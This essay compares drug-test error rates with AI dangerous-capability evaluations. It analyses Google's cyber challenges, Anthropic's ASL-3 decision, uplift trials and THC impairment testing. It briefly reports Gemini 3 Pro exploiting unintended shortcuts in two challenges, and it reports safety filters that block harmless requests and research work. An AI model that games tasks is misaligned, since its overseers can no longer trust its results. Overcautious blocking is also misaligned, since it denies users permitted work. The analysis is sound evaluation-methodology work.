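The invented drug test had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, so we could calculate how many drug users it would miss and how many other people it would wrongly flag. AI developers publish their models' scores on dangerous-capability tests, but they don't publish error rates for the thresholds they apply to those scores, and nobody has the data to calculate them.

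### What an error rate would need

To measure how often a threshold flags harmless models and how often it misses dangerous ones, researchers would need a group of models already known to be harmless and another already known to be dangerous. Sorting models into these groups requires a reference standard. Drug laboratories can check a urine screen against mass spectrometry. A standard for AI models would have to show whether people could use a model to do severe harm that they could not have done otherwise, and researchers cannot test that by letting people try.

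Developers also have not agreed on what would count as a correct flag. Their biology thresholds, like their cyber ones, do not define words such as "significant", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* acknowledges. If a trial showed that a model raised novices' success rate by half, one company could call a flag on that model correct and another a false alarm.

The small number of models is also a problem. Suppose a reference standard existed, and a developer used it to identify ten harmless models, none of which crossed the threshold. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the false-positive rate would run from 0 to 31 percent. The developer would need 183 harmless models, with none flagged, to bring the upper end below 2 percent, the invented drug test's rate. The federal programme tests about four times that many urine specimens on an average day.

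The models would also have to be independent, which they aren't. Developers train them with similar methods on overlapping text, so a quirk that makes a test miss a capability in one model probably affects similar models too. If the correlation between the results of any two models is r, then n models provide about as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1) × r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 models provide about as much information as two independent ones.

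Even if we knew a test's error rates, we could not calculate how often its flags are right without the base rate, which is the share of models that are dangerous. That share changes as models improve. If 1 percent of new models were dangerous, a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of harmless ones would be right in only 8 percent of its flags, though almost every model it cleared would be harmless. If 90 percent were dangerous, 99 percent of its flags would be right, but half of the models it cleared would be dangerous. The rise in positive drug tests at Swedish workplaces took 25 years, but AI capabilities can change substantially within a year, so a base rate estimated from last year's models may not describe this year's.

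### Eleven of 12, then none of 13

Developers can measure the uncertainty that comes from testing a model on a small number of tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives enough detail to calculate it for the company's cyber tests.

Google and an outside partner built 50 hacking challenges, 12 of which they classed as hard. Each challenge tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an attack for a known software flaw. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above Google's alert threshold. Google had expected models to outgrow this set, so it had also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level, but kept its cyber safeguards as a precaution.

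For 11 successes in 12 challenges, the exact 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from about 62 to 99.8 percent. For no successes in 13, it runs from 0 to about 25 percent. The intervals do not overlap, so the new challenges were clearly harder for the model. But the second result is compatible with a model that can complete one in four attacks of this kind. Google would have needed 72 such challenges with no successes to bring the upper end of the second interval down to 5 percent.

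Both intervals assume that the challenges are independent random draws from a larger pool of similar ones, but they aren't. Google chose the 12 because they were the hardest in their set, and experts designed both sets to cover particular skills. A model that solves one challenge tends to solve others that depend on the same skill, so 13 challenges may provide less information than 13 independent draws, in which case the intervals are too narrow.

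The success rate also depends on how Google counts successes. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt would solve a challenge about 10 percent of the time with 10 attempts and 87 percent of the time with 200. The intervals therefore describe how often a model succeeds when it can keep trying, so they apply better to an attacker who can retry unnoticed than to one who gets a single chance.

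On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as solved. Without those two challenges, the score would be nine of 12, with an interval of 43 to 95 percent.

An interval cannot show whether the challenges resemble real attacks or what share of them a dangerous model would solve. Google left those questions to cybersecurity experts, who reviewed the results before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level.

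### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

Google treats a low score on multiple-choice biology questions as reassuring, but a high score as only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The questions test knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and that 99 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones pass a biology exam. A model that fails has about a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 15 percent chance, not much higher than the 10 percent before the exam. Now suppose harmless models improve until 95 percent of them pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous drops back to about 10 percent, and few models fail, so the exam can rarely be used to clear one.

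Something similar has happened with the real exams. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that companies used to rely partly on models scoring below experts to rule out danger. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

A urine screen is one-sided in the same way, but the laboratory can run a confirmatory test on every positive. An AI developer whose model passes the exams has to look for other evidence, which may conflict.

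### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than any its earlier models had needed. It had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

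In the model's system card, the report published with its release, Anthropic listed seven kinds of biology test relevant to this threshold.

| Test | Stated threshold | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people plan a weapon | Uplift up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Probing by biosecurity experts | No number; a written judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors remained |
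| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% counts as reaching the threshold | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
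| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

A rule that flagged a model only if most of the tests indicated danger would have cleared the model. It scored above the experts' average on the virology questions, but so did its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without the new safeguards. It exceeded the upper threshold on only one of the two long tasks. On the weapons knowledge questions it scored one point lower than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

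The planning trial came closest to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points.

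The resulting 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the danger. The small group sizes support that caution. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among nine people, the 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true uplift could be well above 2.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70, further below 2.8. Anthropic released it without ASL-3, even though it scored 55 and 64 percent on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's own rule required more evaluation.

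Anthropic had also made part of the decision before it saw these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to get practice running them. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

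Soon after the release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI asked whether the tests supported the decision. Their *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found several weaknesses. Anthropic had not explained where 2.8 and 5 came from, or published the grading rubric. The upper limit was also puzzling, because five times a baseline of 25 percent is 125 percent. If scores stopped at 100, no model could have reached the level Anthropic associated with significant added risk, so the trial could only have cleared a model or been inconclusive.

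Ho and Berg also criticised one of the laboratory question sets, in which a model has to find errors inserted into published protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The tests as a whole covered little of what sceptics consider the main obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon. They still considered the safeguards largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

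These two conclusions are compatible if switching on a filter requires weaker evidence than saying that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had enough evidence for the filter, but it had difficulty later because it also wanted the threshold to support the claim that a model is dangerous.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in 2023, it hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. When it announced the third version in February 2026, it reported that this had mostly not happened (Anthropic, 2026). Models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which they had approached thresholds but the company could not tell whether they had passed them.

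In biology, for example, Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for helping people with basic training. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed, as it had earlier models, and applied the safeguards.

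Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, based largely on the opinions of experts who had worked with the model. One of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search, while the other two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. With three raters, replacing one could change the overall result considerably.

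*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agreed that the model was probably below the higher threshold. But it objected that the judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had not disclosed any third-party check of it.

### Trials with people

A randomised trial with human participants is the nearest thing to a reference standard, because it measures uplift directly. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

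A non-profit now called Active Site ran a much larger study that summer, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Each participant could work alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

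On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 percent against 55), though that difference just missed significance, and they got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

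A trial can also produce a false negative, and the researchers could estimate how often this one would. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. It would have missed such a model nearly two times in three. By the usual approximation, an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

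The low success rate surprised the experts too. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, about two and five times the actual rates. Developers rely on expert judgement when scores are ambiguous, and here that judgement would have erred towards a flag.

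AI helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A developer using that study as its reference standard would conclude that the models gave substantial uplift, while one using the laboratory trial would find no clear effect. Both studies compared people with and without AI, but the laboratory trial covers more of the practical skill an attacker would need.

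Amazon studied planning on a larger scale and for all four kinds of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 527 non-experts who produced attack plans in one of three groups. One group used only the internet, another had an unreleased model from the start, and the third planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing whether the model had been used.

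The researchers had set the criterion for material uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the scale, both when people used it to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this criterion. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer crossed the threshold.

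In the same study, the result depended heavily on the choice of test. Experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and the model was flagged if at least 10 percent were. It exceeded that threshold for all four kinds of weapon, with between 19 and 69 percent. If the comparison with the internet is the reference standard, three of those four flags were false positives.

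Requiring an improvement in both situations reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a real effect will be missed. If each comparison alone had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. For chemical weapons, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans but not the science, so it did not meet the criterion. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the final measure was an expert's opinion of what would have happened.

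Trials like these take too long to guide most releases. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. METR says companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro that November, it considered early results from the trial, but the Google model in those results was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on every model. That would help calibrate the tests, though each trial would add only a few models to the sample.

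The laboratory trial bears on the decision about Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was among the models participants could use. The trial found no clear sign that this generation of models helped novices finish the work, which suggests that the flag may have been a false alarm. It cannot prove this, because participants could switch between models, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and people with more training or time might have gained more.

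### When a 2 percent chance is enough

Anthropic could have been right to act even if the model later proved not to be dangerous. Under the drug-testing rule for weighing errors, acting has the lower expected harm when the probability of danger exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the harm from a false alarm and C_FN is the harm from missing a dangerous model. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A developer that cannot rule out danger will often estimate a higher probability than that.

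The probability of danger required to flag a model depends heavily on the rule's inputs. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the required probability is 9 percent, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1 percent. No evaluation can show with any confidence that the probability of danger is below 0.1 percent, so a developer who uses the 1,000-to-1 ratio will flag every capable model and has no reason to run the tests. The rule also assumes that safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the required probability rises from 2 percent to nearly 4 percent.

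As in drug testing, the harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Suppose missing a dangerous model does 50 units of harm, filtering a harmless model's answers does one, and withholding a harmless model does 20. Filtering is then worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 2 percent, but withholding the model is worthwhile only above 20/70, or about 29 percent. A developer who puts the probability at 10 percent should therefore release the model with filters.

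The case for acting early is stronger because safeguards take months to develop. METR argues that companies should have them tested and ready before a trial shows they are necessary. A company can also relax a filter later, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. A miss is therefore more harmful with an open model, and a lower probability of danger is enough to justify holding it back. Anthropic reduced the harm from false alarms for some legitimate users by letting vetted organisations apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

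However, over-flagging also does harm, mostly to people outside the company. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The filters pass cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a summary of the system card, reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This may deprive network defenders, as well as attackers, of most of the new model's advantage.

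False positives harm researchers in a similar way. Anthropic restricted access to some research biology capabilities in Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged the model to be below the higher weapons threshold. Much of the knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon is also useful for studying disease, so a filter broad enough to stop an attacker will also block some scientists. The lost research is part of C_FP in the cost rule, but nobody has published an estimate of it, and a company that never measures it will set C_FP too low.

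Frequent flags also make later warnings less credible. Among models with exactly a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, 49 flags in 50 would be false alarms. Outsiders would see a series of warnings and no disasters, which is also what they would see if the models were dangerous and the safeguards had worked. Anthropic has admitted that its uncertainty made its public case for action by others weak. A company can choose to act on a 2 percent probability, but it will struggle to persuade a government or a competitor to make large sacrifices on the same evidence, especially if it has described the last several models in the same terms.

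## What a result above the threshold does not show

A correct positive test for cocaine shows that a worker's urine contained cocaine metabolite at or above the cutoff. Nobody can tell from that concentration alone how much cocaine the worker took, when he took it, or whether he was fit to work. Similarly, an AI model's score above a dangerous-capability threshold does not show how much harm the model could do, and the score may soon be out of date.

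### One concentration, many doses

Suppose the concentration of a metabolite in urine halves every 12 hours. A donor who starts at 3,200 ng/mL reaches 100 ng/mL after five halvings, or 60 hours, while one who starts at 400 ng/mL reaches it after two, or 24 hours. A laboratory could therefore measure the same 100 ng/mL in someone who took a large dose two and a half days ago and in someone who took a small dose yesterday.

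The laboratory measures only the final concentration. Without knowing the starting concentration or the time since the dose, it cannot work out either from that one measurement. The same result would also fit a starting concentration of 800 ng/mL 36 hours earlier or 1,600 ng/mL 48 hours earlier. The HHS rule against telling employers the concentration therefore withholds less information than it seems to.

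One reading can still rule out some explanations. The donor who tested at 1,200 ng/mL blamed an anaesthetic that a doctor had applied ten days earlier. With a 12-hour half-life, the metabolite's concentration would have halved 20 times in those ten days, so it would have had to start at 1,200 × 2²⁰ ng/mL, which is more than a kilogram per litre of urine.

The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed half-life, and half-lives vary between people and even within one person. Nickley and colleagues followed one patient for 17 days, during which the half-life lengthened more than tenfold. A fixed 12-hour half-life would put that patient's first and last readings less than six days apart. They also recalculated figures from a 1988 study of heavy cocaine users and found half-lives of up to 180 hours, with the metabolite still detectable after 21 days. Elimination that slow would make a high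 reading after ten days less absurd, although the donor with the anaesthetic claimed only a single medical dose.

### Correcting for water

A urine concentration also depends on how much fluid the donor has drunk. Some donors drink a lot to dilute a sample on purpose, but ordinary drinking has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a donor's urine contains 240 ng/mL of cocaine metabolite, producing four times as much urine over the same hours would have lowered the concentration to 60 ng/mL. Only the first sample would be positive at the federal cutoffs.

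Laboratories can correct for dilution with creatinine, a waste product from muscle that the body passes into urine at a fairly steady rate. Extra water dilutes the metabolite and the creatinine equally, so dividing the metabolite concentration by the creatinine concentration cancels the effect. If the stronger sample contains 2 milligrams of creatinine per millilitre, it has 120 nanograms of metabolite per milligram of creatinine. The diluted sample contains 0.5 milligrams of creatinine per millilitre, and the ratio is again 120.

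Dilution can decide a result when the dose is almost constant. *Urinary Tetrahydrocannabinol After 4 Weeks of a Full-Spectrum, High-Cannabidiol Treatment* describes 14 patients who took the same cannabidiol product for four weeks, which gave them about 0.8 milligrams of THC a day. Seven tested positive for cannabis and seven negative. Of the characteristics the researchers compared, only the level of creatinine, which indicates how dilute urine is, was significantly associated with the result. With 14 patients, the study could have missed a moderate effect of dose or body weight, but nobody could have ranked these patients by consumption from their test results.

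Even with the correction, a urine test does not measure dose, because the ratio still falls with time and people with more muscle produce more creatinine. *Assessing Cannabis Use in People with Psychosis* rates the corrected concentration as a reasonable estimate of someone's total exposure to cannabis, but not as a reliable sign of recent use in frequent users.

### Positive for weeks after stopping

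Cannabis produces the longest detection windows because THC collects in body fat and returns to the blood slowly. *Excretion patterns of cannabinoid metabolites after last use* (1985) followed 86 chronic users under strictly supervised abstinence. They took 27 days on average to clear the drug. One tested positive for 46 consecutive days at a cutoff of 20 ng/mL, and one took 77 days to drop below the cutoff for ten consecutive days.

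The federal screening cutoff is now 50 ng/mL, which shortens these times, but a positive result still does not establish recent use. *Brain Function Outcomes of Recent and Lifetime Cannabis Use*, a brain-imaging study, took a positive at 50 ng/mL as a sign of use in the past ten days, but noted that very frequent users can stay above that level for a month and occasionally for several months.

A short half-life measured soon after use can hide this long tail. In *Urinary excretion of 11-nor-9-carboxy-delta9-tetrahydrocannabinol and cannabinoids in frequent and infrequent drug users* (1999), researchers sampled prison inmates up to five times a day. Over the first five days, the half-life of the creatinine-corrected metabolite was about 1.3 days in infrequent users and 1.4 days in frequent ones. At 1.4 days, a concentration of 500 ng/mL would fall to 20 ng/mL in six and a half days. A chronic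 user who is still positive after 46 days must have eliminated the metabolite much more slowly for most of that time.

The readings also do not fall steadily. Most of the 86 chronic users had at least one run of negative results, lasting three days on average, before they tested positive again. An employer who saw a negative on Monday and a positive on Friday might conclude that the worker had used cannabis in between, but these people had used none. Body type, demographic details and drug history predicted only moderately well how long someone would keep testing positive, so a physician could not have corrected for differences between people.

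### What a second sample adds

Two samples from the same person are more informative than one because the creatinine-corrected concentration should fall if the person takes no more of the drug. A rise or an unusually small fall suggests new use. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Delta-9-Carboxy-Tetrahydrocannabinol Confirmation and Creatinine Ratio, Random, Urine* gives limits for people who use cannabis less than daily, which a physician applies by dividing the second corrected concentration by the first.

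| Hours between samples | 95% of ratios without new use fall below | Highest ratio without new use |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 | 1.42 | 6.29 |
| 24 to 48 | 1.01 | 2.27 |
| 48 to 72 | 0.853 | 1.47 |
| 72 to 96 | 0.595 | 1.63 |
| 96 to 120 | 0.347 | 0.555 |
| 120 to 144 | 0.146 | 0.197 |
| 144 to 168 | 0.073 | 0.080 |

Suppose a patient's first urine sample contains 60 ng/mL of cannabis metabolite and 0.5 mg/mL of creatinine, and a sample taken 60 hours later contains 150 ng/mL and 2 mg/mL. The uncorrected metabolite concentration has risen two and a half times. Divided by creatinine, it has fallen from 120 to 75 ng/mg, a ratio of 0.625, which is below both limits for that interval. The patient was drinking less water, and there is no reason to suspect new use from these samples.

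A ratio of 1.2 over the same 60 hours would lie between the two limits, and the physician would have to choose which error to risk. Using the lower limit, the physician would wrongly accuse about one abstinent person in 20. Using the higher limit would avoid that error but miss more people who have used the drug again. The higher limit also depends on the single most extreme pair in the original data, which is probably why the highest ratio rises from 1.47 to 1.63 between the third and fourth rows, although the body has had an extra day to clear the drug.

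These limits do not apply to daily users, whose levels fall more slowly. Pope, Huestis and colleagues (2010) set out to build and validate a model for them in *Differentiating new cannabis use from residual urinary cannabinoid excretion*. *Neurocognitive outcomes in adolescents with and without four weeks of cannabis abstinence*, a trial that asked adolescents to give up cannabis for four weeks, used the model to check whether they had. The researchers compared samples taken at least 48 hours apart and accepted a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. If errors were independent, someone who stayed abstinent through four such comparisons would have about a 10 percent chance of being wrongly flagged for new use at least once.

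Toxicologists can also estimate when someone took a drug by comparing substances that the body clears at different speeds. Suppose the amount of a drug halves every two hours and that of its metabolite every 12. The ratio of drug to metabolite then halves every 2.4 hours, since 1/2 − 1/12 = 1/2.4. If the ratio starts at 1 and the laboratory finds one-eighth, about seven hours have passed, whatever the dose. In practice, the body is still making the metabolite while it clears the drug, and a second dose resets the ratio, so toxicologists can rarely be this exact. But they can often safely infer recent use if they find cocaine itself or the heroin marker 6-acetylmorphine, because both disappear from urine within a day.

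*Drug‐facilitated crime*, a review of toxicology findings from 2019 to 2023, concludes that concentrations of THC or its metabolites in blood or urine cannot show when someone last used cannabis.

### THC and driving

The urine test for cannabis measures an acid that has no intoxicating effect. Inhaled cannabis affects people for about three to five hours, but the acid remains detectable for days or weeks, so most of the detection window falls after the effects have ended. None of the seven patients who tested positive while taking the cannabidiol product had reported any psychoactive effect. For tests after an accident, SAMHSA suggests that saliva may be suitable within the first six hours and urine after that. A sample taken that late shows little about the driver's state at the time of the crash.

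Blood is a more promising sample because it contains THC itself. Six US states treat a driver as impaired if blood THC reaches a fixed limit, and 12 more prohibit any detectable amount. In *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes and Blood Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol*, Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025) tested two common limits, 2 and 5 ng/mL, on 190 regular users they had asked to abstain for at least 48 hours. The participants said they had last used cannabis a median of three days earlier.

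Among regular cannabis users who had not used the drug for two days, 24 percent still had at least 2 ng/mL of THC in their blood, and 5.3 percent had at least 5 ng/mL. Forty-three percent had at least 0.5 ng/mL, the lowest concentration the laboratory could measure reliably, and would have broken a zero-tolerance law. Participants above each limit did no worse in a driving simulator than those below it. If no participant was impaired, the 2 ng/mL limit has a false-positive rate of 24 percent among regular users who wait two days before driving.

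The comparison at 2 ng/mL is stronger evidence than the one at 5 ng/mL, because only ten people were above the higher limit. With so few, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. At 2 ng/mL, with 44 drivers above the limit and 143 below, it could have detected a difference about half that size. The researchers also had no group of drivers who never use cannabis, and they relied on saliva tests and participants' own reports to confirm that they had abstained.

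One woman arrived with 16.2 ng/mL of THC in her blood, which was probably her normal level, since she used cannabis on 27 days out of 30. The researchers suspected that she had smoked that morning, but repeated samples pointed against this. After she smoked a cannabis cigarette in the laboratory, her THC rose to 135 ng/mL within 14 minutes and was back to 16.5 about five hours after she started smoking. If the first reading had come from smoking that morning, it should have been higher than the last one. Her driving before she smoked in the laboratory was slightly better than average.

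A blood limit can also miss impaired drivers, because THC leaves the blood quickly. Brands, Zaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, had people who used cannabis one to five days a week smoke a placebo and three strengths of cannabis on separate days. The 35 who finished the trial drove a simulator 30 and 90 minutes after smoking. With the strongest cannabis, average blood THC was 30 ng/mL after 5 minutes, 15 ng/mL after 15 minutes, and 4 ng/mL after 90 minutes. It was lower with the other two strengths. Yet the effects on driving were similar at 30 and 90 minutes. Many of these drivers would have passed a 5 ng/mL limit on the later drive, and a driver whose blood is taken two hours after a crash would be even more likely to pass.

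The strongest cannabis made people weave about 4 centimetres more within their lane than the placebo did, close to the effect an earlier study had found at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent. Brands and colleagues also found a correlation between blood THC and driving, which several earlier studies had not. Each additional 10 ng/mL was associated with about 2.4 centimetres more weaving and slightly slower reactions. Part of this correlation reflects the difference between smoking cannabis and smoking a placebo. When the researchers adjusted for the strength of the cannabis, some of the correlations in the trial disappeared, though many remained.

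In an earlier randomised trial, *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety*, regular users smoked as much as they liked. Their blood concentrations differed, but their driving worsened by similar amounts and did not fully recover until four and a half hours later. In *Driving by frequent cannabis users 'the morning after' last use*, 65 frequent users drove 12 to 15 hours after smoking. They weaved slightly less than 65 people who did not use cannabis, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

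*Are blood and oral fluid Δ9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) and metabolite concentrations related to impairment?* (2021), the broadest summary of the evidence, combined 28 publications. Among mostly occasional users who had inhaled cannabis, blood THC had a correlation of −0.10 with performance and accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. THC in saliva had a correlation of −0.36 and accounted for about 13 percent. The analysis found no significant relationship among people who used cannabis weekly or more, though it had less data on them. Danielle McCartney, who worked on the analysis, cautioned in an announcement from the University of Sydney (2021) that these results do not mean intoxication and impairment are unrelated. THC impairs drivers, but its concentration in blood or saliva is an inconsistent marker of how impaired they are.

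These findings are compatible because blood THC is useful for comparing someone who smoked an hour ago with the same person sober, but much less useful for comparing two strangers at an unknown time after use, which is what a court has to do. Alcohol limits work better because alcohol usually leaves the blood within one or two days, and its concentration rises and falls with impairment. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend combining a blood test with an officer's observations of the driver.

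### Does a higher score mean more danger?

A blood THC test at least measures the substance that impairs the driver. A score on an AI evaluation is less directly related to the harm, and a model with a higher score may not be proportionately more dangerous, or more dangerous at all.

Many tests have a ceiling. The Frontier Model Forum notes that one difficulty in comparing models is that the best ones score almost perfectly on some benchmarks. Examiners often assume that the chance of a right answer is an S-shaped logistic function of the gap between a candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. If the candidate starts level with the question, one extra unit of ability raises the success rate from 50 to 73 percent. If the candidate starts four units above it, the same gain raises the rate from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. On a 50-question test, the second improvement adds about half a right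 answer, which a developer would probably not notice.

Drug laboratories can easily work around a method's upper limit. The method in the adolescent cannabis trial was accurate only up to 500 ng/mL, so technicians diluted stronger samples until they came within range, and could then multiply the result by the dilution factor. AI testers cannot do this with a model, so they have to write harder tasks, as Google did for its cyber tests. A score on the new tasks is not on the same scale as a score on the old ones, and testers need to run several models on both sets to connect the two scales.

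Even a test without a ceiling does not measure harm. Suppose a model must complete all ten steps of an attack, and its success at each step is independent of the others.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 50 to 60 percent on the individual steps hardly changes the danger, while one from 80 to 90 percent more than triples the chance of a complete attack. A developer would therefore want its most precise measurements near the top of the scale, where question sets are worst at distinguishing models. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so the chance of a complete attack may rise less steeply than this. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a developer far from a threshold may be able to accept a modest rise in scores without deeper testing, but that close to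 a threshold, a small rise could be meaningful progress towards it.

Other obstacles lie entirely outside the test. A capture-the-flag exercise covers only some of what a real cyberattack involves, and a biology exam does not measure access to restricted materials or specialised laboratories. Exam scores and practical benefit can differ widely. OpenAI's o3 beat most virology experts on exam questions, but novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks no more often with leading models than without them.

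A low score can mislead too. Developers who test for a bottleneck may have chosen the wrong one. A model that cannot invent a new biological threat might still help someone carry out an existing plan. Developers also usually test models one at a time, while an attacker can combine them. Suppose one model succeeds at planning 90 percent of the time and at execution 20 percent, and a second model has the reverse rates. Either model alone completes both stages 18 percent of the time, but an attacker who uses the better model for each stage succeeds 81 percent of the time.

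Driving researchers measured THC concentration and driving performance in the same people and found only a weak relationship between them. The equivalent for AI would be to compare models' test scores with the uplift the models give in trials, and the Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests using realistic simulations to calibrate simpler tests. This comparison would require many more trials than developers have run. With five models, the correlation between score and uplift would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a relationship strong enough to be useful could easily go undetected.

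### A score has a date

A drug's concentration falls after use, so a late sample understates how much was in the donor's body earlier. People keep finding better ways to use an AI model after its release, so an early score usually understates what the model will be able to do later, even if nobody changes it.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a release, and that abilities nobody could elicit at launch may become accessible months later. A model that fails a test today can therefore pass it later with better tools. In the ten-step attack, a new tool that helps a model catch its own mistakes might raise its success rate at each step from 80 to 90 percent. Its chance of completing the attack would then rise from 11 to 35 percent, even though its weights had not changed since the developer cleared it.

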